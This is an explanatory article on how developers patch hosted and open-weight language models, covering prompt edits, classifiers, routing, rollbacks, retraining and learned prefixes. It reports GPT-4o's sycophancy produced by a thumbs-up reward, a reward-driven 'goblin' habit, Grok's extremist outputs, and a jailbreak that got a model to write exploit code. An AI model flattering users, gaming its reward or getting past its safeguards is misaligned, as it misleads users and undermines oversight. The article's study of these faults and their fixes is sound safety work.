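# Patching AI models after release and keeping track of their versions

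## What can be changed in a model after release

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions, writes text and code, and can carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that offer these models keep changing them after release. They rewrite the instructions a model receives, add filters, retrain it or restore an earlier version, often without changing the product's name. Some of these changes are called patches, a software term for small corrections to a program already in use. How well the term fits depends on how a model comes to behave as it does and how much other software sits between the model and its user.

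### Where the behaviour comes from

The core of a model is a neural network, and the network's most important part is its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. These numbers are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, so that the model learns its tasks from data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

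Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples of the model's intended work. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the score on which answers people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer who wants to correct a released model either repeats some of the later, cheaper training or changes other parts of the system without altering the model's weights.

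A model's weights are usually only one part of an AI product. In the terms Bengio and colleagues use, GPT-5 is a model, while OpenAI's chat service ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts post-release changes by where in such a system they fall. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, for instance through further training or through quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. The system layer includes the standing instructions, the filters, the tools a model may use, the rules that send a request to one model or another, and the amount of computation each answer gets. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model, as well as switching models in mid-conversation.

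### One request through a hosted service

Suppose that in June 2026 someone opens Anthropic's Claude app, selects the new model Claude Fable 5, and asks what an abnormal liver value on a blood test means.

An operator can change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the service puts before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the company updates this text periodically and that the updates do not apply to its API, the interface through which other people's programs send requests. The same model name can therefore come with different instructions depending on whether a user reaches the model through the API. Editing the system prompt can change a model's behavior a good deal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on 22 January 2026 a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, while the model's name stayed the same.

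Developers can also change the classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that screen input. At launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app informed the user. On some later models, the classifiers screen files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that text the user didn't write can therefore trigger them.

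In June, a question to Fable 5 about blood-test results would probably have gone to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August the company rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, and gives the interpretation of lab results as an example of what users could now expect to get through. After the update, a user who asked Fable 5 the same question would probably have got an answer from Fable 5 itself, even though the announcement concerned only the classifier. By then, flagged requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

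A developer can also route conversations to a different model without blocking anything. In 2025, OpenAI's router moved conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations equally well, and it redirected them to that model. OpenAI changed both the weights and the routing without renaming GPT-5 Instant.

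An operator can change how long a model thinks before answering without changing its weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly shortened a third, "Extended", which users choose when they want longer thinking. It restored Extended on 4 February.

Operators can also change a model in ways that go beyond a new prompt but stop short of full retraining. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective for some work on building rival models. The listed methods were modified prompts, steering vectors (numbers added to the network's internal signals while it runs) and light fine-tuning of a small part of the parameters. These interventions would have been invisible to users. Days later Anthropic made them visible, calling the hidden version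 "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog.

Last, a classifier can screen the model's answer and block it, and the operator can retrain that classifier too without changing the model. A product's name does not reliably reflect any of these changes. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. A name may also be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot (a fixed set of weights).

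### Who decides whether a change arrives

OpenAI and Anthropic could make all these changes because they host their models and users reach them over the network. A change by the host reaches every user, whether or not they want it. The host can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

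A change to the service affects only the people who use the part that changed. In spring 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work worse for many of its users, but none of them affected the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and alter them. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded or, as Bengio and colleagues note, guarantee that users will adopt the new one. Whoever holds a copy also decides whether to use a system prompt or a classifier with it, so the developer cannot ensure that a fix made to either will be applied.

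The two categories overlap. Some firms run other developers' models for paying customers, and Abraham and Bucknall examined seven of them. When such a firm serves an open-weight model, its customers, like other users of hosted models, get a correction if the firm installs it.

### What counts as a patch

A patch is a change made after release to correct a particular behaviour, at any layer of the deployed system. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a compact add-on that a vendor sends out between major versions and that customers apply to the model they already have. That definition suits customers who run the model themselves, but it would leave out most of what hosts do, since a host can correct a model without sending its users anything.

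Fable 5 went through several kinds of change in its first months. The suspension on 12 June withdrew the model without correcting anything. The export controls had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting technique that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique, and access returned on 1 July with the classifier in place. The classifier was a patch, because it targeted one behaviour and left the model and its name unchanged. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5.2, which is listed with its own identifier in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026, is a new model release, which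 may repair old faults but gives users a different model.

A rollback replaces a deployed version with an earlier one. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because its answers were overly agreeable. In June, it rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The rollback undid the change in length along with whatever had caused the flags. A patch would have tried to remove the cause of the flags while keeping the change in length.

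Customers can also change models. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, and anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights. They usually do this to adapt the model to a task, such as legal drafting or medical note-taking, rather than to fix a fault. A hospital could fine-tune its copy to stop a recurring error, but this would patch only that copy.

An edit to the system prompt can count as a patch even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because the definition concerns the behaviour of the deployed system. When OpenAI's staff tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool, they noticed that its metaphors mentioned goblins oddly often. Training had begun before the company found the cause, so it added an instruction against the creatures to the prompt. The disposition evidently remains in the weights, and the patch lasts only as long as the instruction does. OpenAI's *Where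 the goblins came from* (2026) supplies a command that removes it. The edit of 12 May 2025 to GPT-4o's system instructions also clearly qualifies, since OpenAI made it so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted an image. The January 2026 edit for a more conversational tone is a doubtful case, because it seems to express a preference about style more than to correct a fault.

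Quantising a model means rounding its weights to save memory and money. This may change the model's behaviour, and Abraham and Bucknall found that hosting firms disclose such transformations incompletely. Quantisation is not a patch, however, because it isn't meant to correct anything. The quantised copy is a derivative of the original model and may need patches of its own.

A fix can also ship with unrelated changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. The same update removed canvas, a feature for writing and coding, from that model. It seems best to call the correction to the answers a patch and all the changes together an update, though this distinction doesn't help a user who wanted both shorter answers and canvas. Changes at several layers can still count as one patch if they serve the same purpose. In October 2025, for example,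 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant and redirected conversations to it, both to help people in distress.

### How far the comparison with software goes

AI models need patches in the same circumstances as other software. A vendor has a product in use, someone reports a fault, and the next major version is some way off. Arif and colleagues put major updates at once or twice a year, but the leading companies now release models more often. OpenAI brought GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking to ChatGPT within three days of each other in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Patches are still needed because the next model may already be in training when someone finds the fault, as happened with the goblins. Companies have also begun to handle reports in ways that resemble software security. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks,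 the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, over how many tasks, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack.

OpenAI could not remove GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins by deleting a faulty line, as it might in ordinary software, because the finished weights contained no such line. It traced the habit to a reward in reinforcement learning that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but during training the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. For later models,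 OpenAI could remove the reward and filter the training data.

Two of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 illustrate the difference between an ordinary software bug and a harmful instruction to the model. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the code cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Engineers needed more than a week to find the error, and they fixed it on 10 April. The other problem came from a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Nobody could tell from reading the line that it would make the model worse at programming, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic discovered the effect by removing lines from the prompt and testing again on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.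 It removed the line on 20 April, four days after shipping it.

It can also be unclear what a correct repair would be, because no specification of all correct behaviour exists for a general-purpose model, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a history of falls, where even an experienced doctor needs time to judge the answer. On other questions, such as euthanasia, people disagree about what a good answer is. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, but calls it a "living document" and revised it at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026. Such revisions can change what counts as a fault even when a model's weights stay the same. The October 2025 revision, for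 example, extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania.

The contrast is only partial, because most commercial software has no complete specification either, and the Claude Code bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. But once the engineers had found the bug, they could state in one sentence what the code should do, which was to clear the old reasoning once, and check that it now did so. The right number of goblins can't be specified that way, since a single one in an answer, as OpenAI concedes, could be harmless or even charming.

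## How developers correct a model they host

A developer who cannot write down every correct answer in advance often learns about a fault from users. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after learning from users that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI later published an account of how its tests had missed the fault.

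### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and evaluate that model for launch. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

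The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the thumbs signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

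A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the frank answer totals 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the flattering one totals 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training now favours the flattering answer.

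OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways. In offline evaluations, the model answered fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

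The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model. Willison (2025) considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

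The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Saturday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

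People mocked the flattery on social media, but OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had already written that its models shouldn't be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of good behaviour, has an entire section on this. OpenAI still trained against this guidance, and it had no test that would have revealed the conflict.

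### What each correction costs

OpenAI used two corrections that weekend, a prompt edit and a rollback. A host can also update a classifier, route some requests to another model, or retrain. Small patches to the weights and learned prefixes are also possible, but they are a separate subject. These options differ in how long they take, how much testing they need, and what else they affect.

| Correction | Documented case | Time taken | What needs testing | Side effect |
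|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Same day that OpenAI judged the update faulty | Ordinary tasks of every kind, since each request carries the prompt | In Claude Code, a line about brevity made programming worse |
| Classifier update | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days, with the model offline | Attacks missed and harmless requests blocked | More harmless coding requests flagged |
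| Rerouting | Sensitive ChatGPT conversations, September 2025 | Under four weeks from announcement to first tests | Which messages the router picks out | Users get answers from a model they did not choose |
| Retraining | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Seven weeks after the version it replaced | Everything the model does | Slightly more factual errors |
| Rollback | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours | Mainly the switch itself, since the old version has already been in use | Loss of the update's improvements |

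A prompt edit is quick because it requires no training, but system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's answers than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's prompts from before and after the correction and found wording that could explain the flattery. OpenAI traced the fault to training, so the old prompt was probably not the main cause. That would explain why the company followed the prompt edit with a full rollback.

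A bad prompt can still do a lot of damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on Musk's social network X. PolitiFact recounts that in February 2025 users discovered someone had manipulated Grok so it wouldn't name Musk in answers about people who spread misinformation, and that in May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. KnowTechie reports that xAI blamed such incidents on rogue employees or unauthorised changes.

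In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. An update to code upstream of the chatbot brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the bad answers the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers changed. They blamed three passages, which told Grok to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, to be engaging and reply "just like a human", and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

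xAI's explanation is that these instructions made Grok echo extremist posts. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had also started hateful exchanges when nobody had provoked it, KnowTechie reports, and Engadget likewise notes Nazi references that came without prompting in some cases. Echoing can't account for those. The instructions may still have contributed in some other way, but a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the weights make possible, and xAI's statement describes no change to the weights.

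Anthropic now tests prompt edits more like changes to the model. The line about brevity in Claude Code's prompt caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing to test the effect of individual lines by removing them. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These steps slow down prompt edits, which seems reasonable for planned changes. In an emergency, a developer may still prefer to edit the prompt before testing it, because the edit can be undone just as quickly.

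Classifier updates are narrower, because a classifier can block one kind of misuse and leave other answers alone, provided it can tell the two apart. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a classifier can learn to block a new jailbreak after someone discovers it. They used six known types of attack on three language models, each with a classifier screening its inputs. The defender saw a few successful attacks of each type, or only one in the hardest case. Another language model then wrote 1,000 variations for each type, and the defender used these together with harmless requests to update the defence.

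Retraining the classifier worked best of the five defences the researchers compared. Given one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and of altered versions the defender had never seen by 93.6%. Filters that looked for patterns in the text also worked well against the original types, but much less well against the altered ones. The retrained classifier improved a good deal when more variations of each attack were written for it, but only modestly when a more capable model wrote them.

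Retraining the classifier raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly, but Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for both training and testing from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The original classifier had probably not been trained on that collection, so the comparison favours the retrained one. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which leaves out the time an attack may go unnoticed. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did about as well against the technique it was trained on, but it raised refusals of harmless requests more noticeably.

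Rerouting sends a message to a model that already handles the problem better. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. By the end of the month the company was testing this, and some people who had chosen GPT-4o objected strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The receiving model needs little new testing, but the router needs more because it has to recognise distress from the text alone. If it fails to, the user still gets the old model's answer.

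### Retraining for conversations with distressed users

In addition to using the router, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant for sensitive conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the results later in October 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in three areas, trained the model to follow them and used them to measure the outcome.

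| Area | Fall in undesired responses in live traffic | Compliant responses in a hard test, August to October version | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI used the same guides for training and for grading the hard test, so the improvement on that test partly reflects the model getting better at following those guides. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the estimated reduction in live traffic was 65%. The clinicians are a more independent check, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the October retraining. They also agreed with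 one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The live figure for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. Together, the three measures make a real improvement likely, but its size is less certain than the headline range of 65 to 80% suggests.

The side effects were small. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 categories of disallowed content. Scores improved in twelve, including several unrelated to mental health, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Differences of two or three points on a test of that size could partly be chance, but they show why a developer has to retest everything after retraining, including subjects the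 new training data did not cover.

OpenAI also eventually reduced sycophancy by retraining. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

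The GPT-4o that OpenAI used for comparison was a version from after the April rollback, so the rollback had still left room to reduce flattery by about 70%. Restoring the previous version had removed the sudden increase in flattery but not the flattery that existed before it, and users lost the update's improvements to memory and problem-solving in science. Because a rollback also brings back old faults, OpenAI kept the adjusted system prompt in use and went on to retrain the model.

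### Why a fault can pass every test and be obvious within days

Evaluations measure only what their designers think to test, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A math test would not have caught it, because a model can solve an equation correctly and still praise the user too much. Testing each change separately didn't catch it either, perhaps because the fault arose only when the changes were combined.

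The A/B test had a different weakness, because it counted thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Flattery would therefore improve the model's results. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but grow suspicious of it over time. OpenAI's first statement says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

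After launch, hundreds of millions of people could compare the new answers with those from the week before and discuss the differences in public. An internal tester who feels that a model is slightly off cannot check in this way whether others have noticed the same thing. The fault was common and skewed everyone's answers in the same direction, so two days were enough for users to notice it.

Tests miss other faults because the situations that trigger them are rare. OpenAI estimates that 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none. About 0.07% of users show such signs in a given week, so an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven, compared with about 350,000 among 500 million weekly users. OpenAI therefore tests these subjects with collections of difficult conversations.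 Someone must first decide which conversations are difficult, and nobody had built such a collection for sycophancy.

Problems with Claude Code took much longer to recognise. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026 and fixed the last of the three causes on 20 April. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so at first the reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. In most sessions, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning kept Anthropic's staff from seeing the bug that made Claude forgetful. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have.

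The other cause was a setting. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking in Claude Code from high to medium because long pauses could make the program seem frozen. In this case, its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting, but it judged the gain in speed worth it. Users disagreed. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. Better tests of the model would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had misjudged what its customers wanted.

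A fault may also be too slight in any single answer for anyone to object. In November 2025, OpenAI looked into GPT-5.1's verbal habits and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming, and it identified the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. Counting words over millions of answers could reveal the habit, but only if someone had a reason to count that word. OpenAI included "goblin" because a safety researcher had happened to see a few mentions of it and asked for it to be counted.

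OpenAI has since tried to make tests before launch more like real use. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a method in which the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the new answers automatically. OpenAI used the labels to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of answers might violate the harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI calls the method experimental because its estimates sometimes differ markedly from what the company observes in production, but says that in earlier research the method could predict whether a very large increase in misbehaviour was coming. Replaying conversations this way could have revealed GPT-4o's flattery if the labelling program had been set up to look for it. It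 would not have shown how users change their behaviour after weeks of praise, because each replay ends after one new answer.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, to treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

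Outsiders can check that OpenAI has kept some of these promises. The GPT-5 system card had a section on sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, and both still appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT. That card has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. This resembles the early trial it had promised, but partners are a more select group than volunteers.

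OpenAI's announcements have become more informative. In the release notes for an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, it said only that users tended to prefer the new version and that describing the difference was still a research problem. In its 16 March 2026 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, it told users that the model would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI has been less consistent about limitations. It listed them in a June 2025 entry on voice mode, but not in the entries for the text models' updates of February, March and May 2026. It described the January 2026 cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time in an entry dated 4 February, when it was correcting its mistake. The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant is missing from the model release notes and appears in a separate set of notes for ChatGPT.

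The promise to block launches is harder to assess from outside, but the August 2026 card describes one relevant decision. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol gave unacceptable responses 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the version it was replacing. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. It released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and it said it would investigate why the results differed.

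This decision can be defended, because the simulations are deliberately adversarial, their failure rates don't represent normal use, and the new model still did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 83.9%. But in May 2025 OpenAI had committed to letting such indirect measurements block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Online experiments are also especially weak evidence about rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so an experiment with a million messages would include about 500. If the old model mishandled one in a thousand of those and the new one three in a thousand, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

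## Small patches to the model itself, and whether they remove a fault

Retraining a model means testing everything again, while a smaller change would take less computing and might be easier to check. Researchers have tried putting learned numbers in front of the input, editing a single association inside the network, and adding the difference between two sets of weights to the model's own. All of these methods can change a model's behaviour within a few hours of computing, and some within minutes. It is much less clear whether they remove the fault or only hide it.

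### A learned prefix

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. Arif and colleagues placed 50 additional vectors in front of the user's text and set their values by training, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. These vectors form a matrix P with 50 rows and 4,096 columns, so P has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of 7 billion. P works like a system prompt, except that its vectors need not correspond to any words.

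Training P requires a teacher, a model that already behaves better. Let π_safe(· | x) stand for the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token after a prompt x, and π_base(· | P, x) for those of the original model with P in front of the prompt. Ideally, training would choose P to minimise

E_x KL( π_safe(· | x) ‖ π_base(· | P, x) )

where E_x is the average over a representative set of prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another, and it is zero if they agree. Suppose the teacher begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, while the original model has 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If P moves the original model to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

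This calculation needs the teacher's exact probabilities, which a company that offers its model only through an API may not provide. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the objective in two stages that need only the teacher's text. They begin with supervised fine-tuning. The teacher writes an answer y to each prompt, always picking its most probable next token, and the procedure adjusts P to make that answer likely by minimising

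L₁(P) = − Σ_t log π_base(y_t | P, x, earlier tokens of y)

where y_t is the token at position t. Direct preference optimisation follows. It compares a good answer from the teacher, y_w, with a bad one from the original model, y_l, and minimises

L₂(P) = − log σ(β r), with r = log( π_P(y_w | x) / π_base(y_w | x) ) − log( π_P(y_l | x) / π_base(y_l | x) )

Here π_P is the patched model, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The quantity r is positive when the patch has raised the good answer's probability by a larger factor than the bad one's. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear contrast. For toxicity, which they scored from 0 to 1, the teacher's answer had to score at most 0.5 and the gap between the two answers had to exceed 0.3.

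Both stages were necessary. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave fluent text that was almost as toxic as before, and the patched model still preferred the safer answer only about half the time, as it would by chance. Preference optimisation alone cut toxicity but made the text incoherent. Training also worked better when P began as the vectors of a short written instruction to be safe, with 82% of test prompts then producing no toxic text, compared with 34% when P began as random numbers.

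### What the prefix changed

The researchers tested for toxicity using sentence openings that tend to make models produce abuse. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and an opening counted as a failure if at least one continuation was toxic.

| Model | Unpatched | Written safety prompt | Learned prefix | Safer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
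| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix did far better than a written instruction, and on two models it did better than the teacher. This is plausible because the preference stage used the least toxic of the teacher's 25 answers to each prompt. As a side effect, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell slightly for Llama-2 (from 45.7% to 45.1%) and Llama-3 (from 66.0% to 65.9%), and further for Aya-23 (from 49.4% to 44.0%).

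A second experiment tested a patch for gender bias on Llama-2 and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model built on Llama. The patch cut the share of the models' sentences that contained a gendered word, such as "he" or "her", from about 30% to 1% or less. It also made some of the text worse. The patched Vicuna-7B continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with almost the same sentence about a sociable friend who enjoys travelling, which avoids gender but has nothing to do with either prompt.

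The third experiment tested refusals by giving 320 harmful requests to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that follow instructions too readily. The unpatched models complied with 68 to 70% of the requests. A written safety prompt reduced this to 28 to 57%, and the prefix reduced it to zero. The prefix also stopped three kinds of automated jailbreak that had succeeded every time against the unpatched models, though the most adaptive of them had only five attempts per request. These perfect scores warrant some caution. The patched models and their teachers match to four decimal places on a measure of fluency, which is surprising for answers drawn at random. The experiment also did not count how many harmless requests the patched models refused.

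Training a prefix took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with about 96 GPU-hours for the detoxified teacher. This comparison understates the compute needed for the patch, since somebody has to make the teacher first. The patch is easier to distribute than the full model because it is a 4.71-megabyte file, while Llama-2-7B takes up 13 gigabytes.

Arif and colleagues also trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common alternative that adds a pair of small matrices beside many of the model's weight matrices. It had about 200 times as many parameters as the prefix and cut toxicity slightly more, by 73% compared with 69%. But it slowed the model's answers by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix.

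### Rewriting one association

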